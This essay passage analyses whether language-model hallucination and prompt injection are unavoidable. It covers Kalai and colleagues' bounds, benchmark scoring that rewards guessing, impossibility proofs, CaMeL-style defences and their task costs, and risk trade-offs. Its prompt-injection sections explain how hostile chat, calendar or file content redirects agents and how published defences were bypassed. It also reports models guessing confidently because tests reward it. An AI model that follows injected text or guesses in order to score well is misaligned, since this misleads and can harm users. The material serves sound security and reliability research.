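The term δ connects the bound to current training methods. In pretraining, developers minimise cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives low probability to text that people actually wrote. If the model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this scaling, so δ is zero when training reaches a point where the slope is zero. Good pretraining makes δ small, and when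 δ is small, the model can't avoid errors on statements that it can't classify.

The formula also has to allow for models that never make errors. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, work through a model that writes nothing except "I don't know". It fails the Is-It-Valid test on almost every valid statement, and valid statements are half of the items, so 2 × err_iiv is close to 1. Its only output is a sentence that makes up little of ordinary text, so δ is also close to 1. The two terms cancel, so the formula allows this model to avoid errors by imitating its training text very badly.

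### Birthdays and facts that appear once

The bound matters only where the Is-It-Valid test is hard. Spelling is easy to judge because it follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, which is why language models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nothing distinguishes a person's one correct date from the 364 wrong ones. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

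To estimate how often a base model will face a birthday it has never seen, they use a method Alan Turing devised for a more general problem. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, 20 of them from species she saw only once. Turing's method estimates the probability that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't seen as 20/100, or 20 percent. Seeing many species only once suggests that many more remain unseen.

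The same reasoning applies to facts in training text. In the paper's example, 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, perhaps in a single obituary. About 20 percent of the birthdays that come up in future will then be ones the training text never mentioned. A calibrated base model that offers a date for all of these would be right by luck once in 365 tries, so its error rate would be

0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 0.1995

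or almost exactly 20 percent.

It is easy to misread this as a claim that models forget facts they have seen only once. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can get about as low as this estimate, and the model in their proof remembers every date in its training text, including those that appeared once. It goes wrong only on people whose birthdays it has never seen. The facts seen once serve as a measure of how much is missing. (Real models may well forget some of them too, which would add to the errors.)

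The full theorem subtracts some terms for chance and for the number of possible answers:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once divided by the number of training examples, N. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question c, and the 2 stands for its two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". (If questions differ in how many wrong answers they have, the theorem uses the smallest number.) The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent. The paper's example doesn't fix N, but with a billion training examples and perfect calibration it gives

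0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − 0 ≈ 0.19

So the model must get at least about 19 percent wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops below 8 percent because the allowance for chance is much larger.

This setting is artificial because every fact is random and independent of the others, each fact can be written in only one way, and the training text has no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to raise error rates, which is reasonable, since real text contains many falsehoods that a model can repeat.

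The meaning of "fact" in the original framework is a more serious limitation. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework treats a statement as true only if it belongs to the body of possible documents. A model trained on text from Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something not in Wikipedia, even if it was true. This hardly affects birthdays, where an unsupported guess is nearly always false, but it matters much more for a model that draws correct conclusions from what it has read.

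### Why invented citations are a different case

The birthday argument is weakest for invented references, the failure that has caused lawyers the most trouble. Kalai and Vempala wrote in 2023 that they saw no statistical reason for models to hallucinate references to books and articles, because authors want attention and their work is usually mentioned in several places. If few references appear only once in the training text, the lower bound on the rate of invented references is close to zero.

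Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which appeared in *Nature* as a revised version of the 2025 paper. They suggest that hallucinations may also arise because a neural network stores references less reliably than a database of titles built from the same training text. Chatbots can get even well-documented works wrong. In the 2025 paper, three chatbots without web search gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

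Letter counting is a clearer example of a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that the word DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. The model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't receive most of the letters separately. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly, which shows that a better model can get the answer from the same information.

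Court decisions probably fall between birthdays and famous books in how often they appear in training text. Judges and lawyers cite leading cases thousands of times, while some minor rulings may appear once or not at all. But a lawyer who asks for a supporting case doesn't need the model to guess at a ruling it has never seen. Although the bound explains why a calibrated base model invents some facts, it doesn't show that a legal research tool has to invent cases.

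### Declining to answer

In a section headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models," Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper gives an example of a system that would not hallucinate. It combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it responds to everything else with "I don't know". On its web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI says that no model will ever be 100 percent accurate, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, but that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

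The two claims are compatible because an unanswered question lowers accuracy without adding a false statement. If nobody recorded a medieval farmer's birthday, no model can supply it, but a model can decline to answer instead of inventing a date.

The lower bound already allows for abstaining, so a model that abstains doesn't refute it. A base model outputs "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in similar places in its training text, and people seldom write down what they don't know. A model that abstains much more often no longer matches that text, so its miscalibration, δ, rises and the minimum error rate falls. Miscalibration in this sense isn't necessarily a defect, since it only measures how far the model departs from its training text.

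The bound supports calling hallucination "intrinsic" only for a model that developers have trained to match its training text and that answers about as readily as that text does. It doesn't cover every product built on such a model, because developers can train the model further, let it consult a database or place a program between its output and the user. The claim that language models will always hallucinate is about the whole product, so the proof doesn't establish it.

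But the calculator with a database doesn't settle whether hallucination is built into current methods either, because a program that answers only a fixed set of questions is far less useful than ChatGPT. The difficulty is getting a general assistant to abstain at the right moments, which it can do only if there is some way to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

Such signals exist but are imperfect. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's internal activity helps to predict whether its answer is right. In the *Nature* version of their paper, they had four leading models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Their published scores imply that the share of wrong answers fell from 28–47 percent, depending on the model, to 9–20 percent, though the models also lost some correct answers. In most of the remaining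 errors, the model must have given the same false answer twice or failed to notice that its answers differed. So abstention can in principle prevent hallucination, and simple versions already remove a large share of it, but nobody has yet shown that a general assistant can remove all of it and stay useful.

### Later training and tests that reward guessing

In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, the base model's confidence matched its accuracy well, and the match got worse after post-training. Post-training does reduce hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that a base model picks up from its training text. But further training on new information can lower a model's hallucination rate at first and then raise it, according to a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues that the 2025 paper cites.

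Released models still guess at answers. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. The models gave three different expansions, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy", none of which was the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three models had been through post-training, so the bound on base models can't by itself explain why their answers didn't express uncertainty.

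Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of tests, which usually rewards a lucky guess but not "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still have scored lower under its grading guide than an answer containing a hallucination. Adding a separate hallucination test does little good if developers choose between models mostly by their scores on the other tests.

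In the experiment with repeated questions, answering twice and abstaining on disagreement reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their standard accuracy scores. A developer who looked only at those scores would have rejected the method. Similarly, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini tried to answer almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

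This cause is partly a technical fact and partly a choice by the field. When a wrong answer loses no points, guessing scores higher on average than declining to answer. But people chose to score models this way, and they had alternatives. Earlier versions of the American SAT deducted points for wrong answers, as some Indian entrance exams do, and researchers have studied penalties for errors for decades.

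A single company may have limited room to change this, because a model trained to admit uncertainty will look worse on public rankings than rivals trained to guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat the scoring as a collective problem and want to change the tests that everyone uses. Still, no company has to use public rankings to decide what to train or release. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and an explanation based on shared tests spreads the responsibility across the industry. The explanation could still be right, but OpenAI could have scored its own models differently without waiting for other companies.

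Kalai and colleagues also haven't shown how much of the problem the tests cause. Their experiment shows that ordinary accuracy scores penalize one way of reducing errors. It doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules, which would be the direct way to find out whether better tests produce fewer hallucinations. Even so, the *Nature* version describes hallucination as an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". That is fair for the guessing that scoring encourages, but less convincing for confident errors that a model repeats every time, because rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty helps only if it can detect that uncertainty.

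### Search and source checking

A model that can look things up doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Kalai and Vempala say their analysis justifies having the model consult a database of facts as it writes, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text, because a database stores references more reliably than a network does. Xu and colleagues also call outside knowledge a potentially effective remedy, but they consider its use at scale in real-world tasks an open problem.

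Search moves some errors to other parts of the process. It may return nothing useful, and training on tests that reward guessing still encourages the model to answer. Search also does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters, where no fact is missing. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated despite retrieving real documents, and a model can also misreport a document it has been given.

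Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make statements that an available source doesn't support, because a developer can compare the answer with the source and discard those statements. They report that OpenAI reduced these errors in GPT-4 more than it reduced errors about the world in general.

Checking can also introduce errors, however. Suppose a model produces 1,000 case citations, 60 of them invented, and a program looks each one up in a database. If the program catches 95 percent of the invented citations, 3 get through. If the database is missing 2 percent of the real cases, the program also rejects about 19 real citations. Looking up a case shows only that it exists. A brief can cite a real decision for something the judge never said, and catching that requires a person or another model to read the decision.

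These are ordinary engineering errors, and developers can reduce them with larger databases and better checks. Neither the birthday bound nor the computability theorem sets a minimum for them.

### Whether a different architecture would help

One argument for a new kind of model is that current language models produce one token at a time, so they may begin a sentence they can't finish truthfully. After writing "Adam Kalai was born on", a model has to supply a date. Kalai and Vempala mention a 2023 paper in which Zhang and colleagues attribute some hallucinations to this. A system that planned a whole statement before writing any of it might detect that it lacked the information to complete it.

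Kalai and Vempala reply that, statistically, writing word by word makes no difference. Any set of probabilities over whole documents corresponds exactly to a set of probabilities for each next word, so a model trained on whole documents would face the same bound. The bound doesn't depend on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, though they concede that limits on computation may still make word-by-word writing a problem for transformers.

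Architecture has mattered a great deal for other errors. In the 1980s and 1990s, the leading language models were trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues consider two sentences that begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", but a trigram model predicts the next word only from "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it must get at least half of the endings wrong, whatever its training data. This limit is intrinsic to trigram models, but networks that process the whole sentence don't have it.

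Other theorems make it less likely that a new architecture alone would be enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), whose work the 2025 paper summarises, show that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. *Innovation* similarly ties hallucination to how much of a model's output is absent from its training text. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) instead links it to using storage as efficiently as possible.

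These results describe idealised systems and don't predict any product's error rate. But they concern what a system has to learn and how much it attempts to answer, and changing the architecture changes neither. A better network could count letters correctly and might stop garbling well-known citations, but it could not work out a birthday that its training text never mentioned. It would still have to look the date up or leave the question unanswered.

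## The view that vulnerability to hostile input is built in

Prompt injection requires an attacker, whereas a model can invent a court case without anyone trying to mislead it. The attacker writes text for the model to read and can keep rewriting it until it works. Many security specialists doubt that anyone can make current models immune, because a model receives its instructions through the same channel as the text it is given to read.

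### What fixed SQL injection

David C wrote his December 2025 article partly to warn security staff against assuming that prompt injection will go the way of SQL injection.

Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name. In the vulnerable design, the program pastes whatever the visitor typed into the text of a database command and sends the result to the database engine. The engine then determines which parts are commands, so a visitor can add a command by typing one in the database's language. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs. The engine parses the command separately from the name, so it can only compare what the visitor typed with the names on file, and a typed command matches none of them.

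This works because the engine handles commands and data differently, and the programmer can specify in advance which text is which. Fixes for related flaws rely on the same separation. Some ARM processors, for example, tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tags.

In a language model, by contrast, any earlier token can affect the prediction of the next one, whoever wrote it. Developers mark who wrote each part of a prompt and train models to give some parts priority. But the markers are also input that the model has learned to weigh, and nothing guarantees that it will follow them. David C describes such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one.

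The boundary between instructions and data is also hard to define precisely. A user who asks for a summary of an email wants the email to affect the answer. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The text in the app is both data and a list of instructions. An agent that never followed instructions found in data would be useless here, so the agent has to judge which ones to follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats a precise definition of the separation as an open research question, and achieving it as a goal to pursue "if attainable".

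David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. For example, a print service that can open every file in a company might print the payroll file for an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Programmers can fix this by making the service check the employee's permissions first. A language model is inherently confusable because it can't reliably identify who a request came from.

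He concludes from this that developers should assume an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and ask what the worst result would be. In his view, filters that block known phrases offer little protection because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

### OpenAI's statements

Two weeks after David C's article, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It added that the nature of the attack makes deterministic security guarantees challenging. A deterministic guarantee rules out an action no matter what text the model reads, whereas training can only make the action less likely.

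A company selling a browser agent has little to gain from telling customers this, which makes the statement more credible, but the statement also lowers expectations before the next attack. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who said that hunting for attacks can catch obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". He doubted that the trade-off made sense for everyday users.

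In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* put more weight on designing systems so that a successful attack can do only limited harm. OpenAI's reason is that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible lies. To catch them, a filter has to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker but expects some customers to lie convincingly, so it uses software to cap refunds. OpenAI looks for combinations of a "source", through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a "sink", an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. One of its safeguards, Safe Url, tries to detect when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either asks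 the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

OpenAI also expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human worker. Even if that is right, people often fall for scams, so a model could be much better than a person at resisting them and still be worth attacking.

### An older problem in image recognition

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2014, years before ChatGPT appeared. They showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe them as still an open problem after more than a decade.

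Researchers proposed many defences, and most did not last. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and a seventh in part. A defence can do well against existing attacks and still fail against one designed to defeat it.

Researchers also disagreed about whether making a classifier more robust must make it less accurate. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple classification problem in which it must, because an attacker can easily alter some of the clues that improve accuracy. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that in common image collections, pictures of different things differ enough that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. They attributed the tradeoff seen in practice to training methods.

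Neither result transfers directly to prompt injection. Image researchers can define an attack precisely, for example as changing each pixel by no more than a set amount, and for small enough changes they can sometimes prove that a classifier will keep its answer. Someone writing a hostile web page has no such limit. But the dispute is still a useful warning, because years of failed defences left researchers unsure whether the obstacle was the problem itself or the way they trained their models.

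### Proofs and failed attempts

SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 of the language-model defences they faced. That is a strong reason to think similar defences will probably fail too, but a different kind of defence might still work. A proof of impossibility would also cover defences that nobody has thought of.

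In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem". In the next paragraph, they make the more defensible statement that they "honestly don't know" whether anyone could build a model that processes trusted commands and untrusted input through the same channel and is immune to such attacks.

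Two papers from 2026 do offer proofs. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, study models that convert trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same kind of internal numbers. They ask how well an ideal observer could tell from these numbers which source a piece of text came from. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

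error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of numbers from the two sources differ. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If TV is 0.98, even the ideal observer is wrong 1 percent of the time.

At the model's first step, the two sources must overlap somewhat, because a word such as "the" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. By later steps, the model has mixed in information about the context and could in principle have separated the sources completely. Pant and colleagues assume that it hasn't. That assumption is probably true of today's models, but a full impossibility proof would have to establish it.

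Their security standard also doesn't fit well with the claim that perfect prevention is impossible. It requires a model's decisions about refusals and tools to stay exactly the same when someone re-encodes the untrusted text without changing its meaning. A model would fail if it made a harmful tool call with probability 0.0001 for one version and 0.0002 for another, but it would pass if it obeyed every injected instruction, however the attacker encoded it. The argument about training has a similar gap. Pant and colleagues point out that a finite number of training examples can't certify behaviour on infinitely many encodings, but a model can behave well without anyone being able to certify it.

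The second proof, in *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), concerns wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. A simplified version places all prompts on a line from 0 to 1 according to how dangerous the model's response would be, with everything below 0.5 counted as safe. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone turns 0.4 into 0.4 and 0.499 into 0.499. If similar prompts always get similar rewrites, the wrapper must also leave a prompt at 0.5, exactly on the boundary, unchanged. It can change prompts just past the boundary only slightly, and under further assumptions some of them remain unsafe.

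This theorem doesn't cover a wrapper that makes abrupt decisions, such as blocking a prompt outright, or a change to the model itself. Pant and colleagues also exclude systems in which software outside the model decides which tools it may use. Researchers have therefore proved that particular kinds of defence can't be perfect, under assumptions that are open to question. Nobody has proved that every useful language model must remain open to hijacking, let alone every product built on one.

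### Why rare successes still recur

Even a very good defence that isn't perfect will probably fail again under sustained attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a success rate of 1 percent and 100 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634

or about 63 percent. Cutting the success rate to 0.1 percent lowers the figure to just under 10 percent, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is back at 63 percent. When attempts cost almost nothing, a tenfold improvement in the defence may only make the attacker send ten times as many messages.

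Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model reliably resists a message, sending the same message 100 times achieves nothing. But attackers learn from their failures, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. David C sees an opportunity for defenders, because attackers who have to refine an attack often leave a trail of failed tool calls. If a company notices and shuts the attacker out after 10 attempts, the chance of a successful attack in the example falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent.

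A low failure rate is less reassuring for attacks than for hallucination. A chatbot that is wrong 1 percent of the time makes most of its errors where little is at stake, but an attacker picks the target, and one success may be enough to empty an account. The number of attempts also seems to be rising. SC Media cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32 percent more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. A developer could therefore substantially lower the rate of successful attacks and still see new break-ins every year.

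### Limiting what hostile text can do

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design meant to limit the damage a model can do when it is confused. It puts ordinary software between the model and its tools rather than trying to make the model resist injection.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *CaMeLoT* and give a sample plan for a user's request that an agent find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm.

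1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but none of the chat messages, and writes a short program. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. A conventional piece of software called an interpreter runs this program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a second, "quarantined" model, which reads the chat messages but has no tools. The interpreter stores the address it returns, with a label recording where the address came from and who may read it.
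4. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a security policy, which is a piece of ordinary code. The policy checks the labels and either allows or refuses the call.

A hostile message in the channel could trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address. It could not add a step that forwards the user's other emails, because the model that wrote the plan never read the message. The policy can also block sending anything to an address that came from an untrusted source. CaMeL's design resembles a parameterised query, the fix for SQL injection, because the plan's structure is settled before the hostile text arrives and the text can only fill a slot in it. This gives something like that fix outside the model, though there is no counterpart inside it.

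The guarantee doesn't rule out all prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a user who asks a similar agent to email today's schedule to his boss. A malicious calendar entry couldn't change who receives the email or make the agent do anything else, but it could change what the email says, so the boss might get a false schedule.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. CaMeL treats the user's own request as trusted, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an attacker can get a user to put hostile text into it. Someone has to write a correct policy for each tool, which they expect to become unmanageable in companies with hundreds of them. They also point out that information can leak indirectly, for example through how long a step takes. (Both work for a security company, and they propose additions to CaMeL.)

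The interpreter also has to track its labels without gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes ways for secret information to escape CaMeL's tracking. One arises because the interpreter relabels a variable only when the program changes it. If a secret causes the program to skip a change, the unchanged variable reveals something about the secret without carrying a label. CaMeL has no formal proof that would exclude such gaps, and its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues had a reason to look for faults, because they built a rival system with machine-checked proofs. The faults they found are ordinary programming faults that better software can remove, which is a different sort of problem from a model that can't identify the source of its instructions.

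### The cost in completed tasks

The main objection to CaMeL is that it can stop an agent from doing its job. Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary office work and plants attacks in what they read. Each agent tried each of the 16 tasks three times. Without any attacks, CaMeL running on GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 attempts with its policies switched off and 18 with them on. With a second model, MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 and 18, respectively.

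With its policies on, CaMeL resisted the attack in all 588 attacked runs that finished. With them off, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 runs. On these figures, keeping the planning model away from hostile text stopped most attacks, and the policies stopped the remaining 1 percent or so but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. This comparison probably understates how much the policies help, because the attacks came from a fixed list, and an attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the values that only the policies protect. There were also few tasks, so the completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way.

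Other reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all AgentDojo attacks at "comparable task performance". *AgentSys* (2026), which also presents a competing design, reports that no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent when both used the older GPT-4o-mini. The reduction probably depends on the model, the kind of task and how strict the policies are. For example, a policy that refuses every payment based on an outside document will block genuine bills as well as fraudulent ones.

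Better design seems to recover some of the loss. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a similar system called FIDES, which hides outside data from the planning model only when reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. It also completed 8 percent more tasks on average than a basic agent when using GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Garby and colleagues' own agent, using GPT-5.2 with its protections on, completed 36 of 48 banking attempts, at least as many as CaMeL completed without policies.

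That agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both exceptions, the agent followed the user's request to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. To allow such tasks, Garby and colleagues let the agent approve some outside data for sensitive uses when it writes its plan. Removing that permission blocked the attack, but on one model it also reduced completed attempts from 36 to 30.

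Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers considered the same payment case and excluded it from the threats they were defending against. This case may be the closest this research has come to finding an intrinsic limit. When a user wants an agent to act on a stranger's text, someone or something has to judge whether the text is honest, and a label showing where it came from isn't enough to determine that.

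### Uses to give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. They propose building narrower agents in which untrusted text, once read, cannot trigger any consequential action. A strict example is a customer service bot that can only choose from a short list of actions, such as showing the link to a customer's last order, and never reads the result of its own action. Nothing hidden in the result can hijack the bot, but it can do only what is on the list.

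Meta has a looser rule, which it calls the "Agents Rule of Two". As Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains it, an agent working without human approval may have any two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person has to be involved. An agent that reads strangers' emails and the company's files would then need approval before sending anything out.

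The rule is easy to apply but doesn't guarantee safety. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, said at a June 2026 conference that researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the three, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Human approval can also fail, because tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

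Where such measures leave too much risk for a system, David C's advice against using a language model still applies. A company might accept the risk of a hostile email spoiling a summary, but it should not accept the risk of one moving money from its main account. If its only protection against that is the hope of the model detecting the attack, it should not use a language model for the job.

Following this advice means giving up features that customers want. SC Media's undated article reports that no mainstream software for running agents had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern behind it. It also observes that the most valuable agents read a user's private data, take in outside material and act on both, a combination that makes them dangerous.

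## The view that the remaining failures are a chosen trade-off

People who see the remaining failures as a trade-off argue that every useful system is less safe than it could be, so a failure rate above zero can be the right one. A chatbot that refused every legal question would never invent a court case, and an agent that never read email would be safe from hostile messages, but few customers would want either. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports that AI makers could do more to limit hallucination but are putting speed and scale first. If so, the failure rate is partly a choice, though not necessarily a good one.

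### Why the best failure rate is rarely zero

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should try to reduce the combined cost of accidents and accident prevention. A national speed limit of 10 miles per hour would prevent most road deaths, but hardly anyone wants one.

American courts have a formula based on the same idea. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide who should pay for a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody on board. He proposed that someone who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

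B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice one compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent.

Suppose a company answers a million legal questions a year, and each false answer costs somebody $20 on average in wasted work.

| Safeguards | Yearly cost | False answers | Harm | Cost plus harm |
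|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Automatic citation check | $200,000 | 20,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Citation check and human review | $500,000 | 10,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |

The citation check costs $200,000 and prevents $600,000 of harm, so leaving it out would be negligent. The company may reasonably skip human review, which costs another $300,000 but prevents only $200,000 more harm, so the best failure rate here is 2 percent.

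That answer depends on how much false answers and human review cost. If each false answer cost $40, review would prevent $400,000 of harm and be worth buying. It would also be worth buying if it became cheap enough. So it could be negligent in 2026 to accept the same failure rate that was a sensible compromise in 2023.

Software engineers use a similar idea called an error budget. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running large online services, explains that each further improvement in reliability may cost 100 times more than the previous one. Users may not notice the improvement, because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does. Managers therefore set a target, such as answering 99.99 percent of requests successfully, and the remaining 0.01 percent is the budget. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet that target.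 Developers may release new features as long as some of the budget is left. If they use it up, they stop releasing features while they make the service more reliable.

Google also gives an example of how to choose the target. A service earns $1 million, and engineers could raise its success rate from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. The improvement is worth

$1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900

so they should make it only if it costs less than that. But this calculation counts only the service's revenue, while Hand's formula counts the victim's loss. The two may be close when a web page fails to load. They can be very far apart when an agent deletes a customer's files.

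Error budgets are also harder to run for AI. A failed web request usually produces an error that monitoring software can count, but a hallucination looks like a successful answer. To know whether a product is within its budget, the developer has to estimate the hallucination rate from tests or by checking a sample of real answers.

### How confident a model should be before it answers

For hallucination, the trade-off is between false answers and unanswered questions. Kalai and colleagues blame much of today's guessing on tests that give no credit for abstaining. They propose a scoring rule that makes the trade-off explicit. The examiner picks a number t between 0 and 1 and tells the model in advance. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

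If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays if this is greater than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

p − pt − t + pt > 0

p > t

So the model should answer only when its confidence is above t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, but the *Nature* version has 3.) At 80 percent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70 percent, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and gives the ordinary accuracy score, under which guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

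Raising the threshold also loses correct answers. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent over 1,000 questions would get 500 right and 500 wrong if it answered them all. With a threshold of 0.75, it would answer 250 and get about 219 right and 31 wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, it would answer 100 and get 95 right and 5 wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 therefore prevents 26 errors but loses 124 correct answers, and the model could eliminate errors entirely only by not answering at all.

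The right threshold depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity of an elevator. They describe OpenAI's published guidance as a vague ranking that puts a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking doesn't determine how often a model should abstain, because any threshold above zero is consistent with it.

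Researchers can measure the confidence threshold a model follows when nobody has given it one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B generally answered unless its confidence was below 38.6 percent. Under the scoring rule, that threshold is right if a wrong answer loses 0.386/0.614, or about 0.63 points. That penalty might suit a pub quiz, but a lawyer would want a much higher one. The measurement can't show whether someone at Google wanted this behaviour or it simply came out of training.

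Developers also cannot yet get a model to apply whatever confidence threshold they ask for. When Kalai and colleagues included the scoring rule in each question, four leading models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Having each model answer twice and compare its answers improved the scores at every penalty. Some of the remaining errors therefore come from overconfidence, and a developer who chose a threshold of 0.75 would not have chosen those errors.

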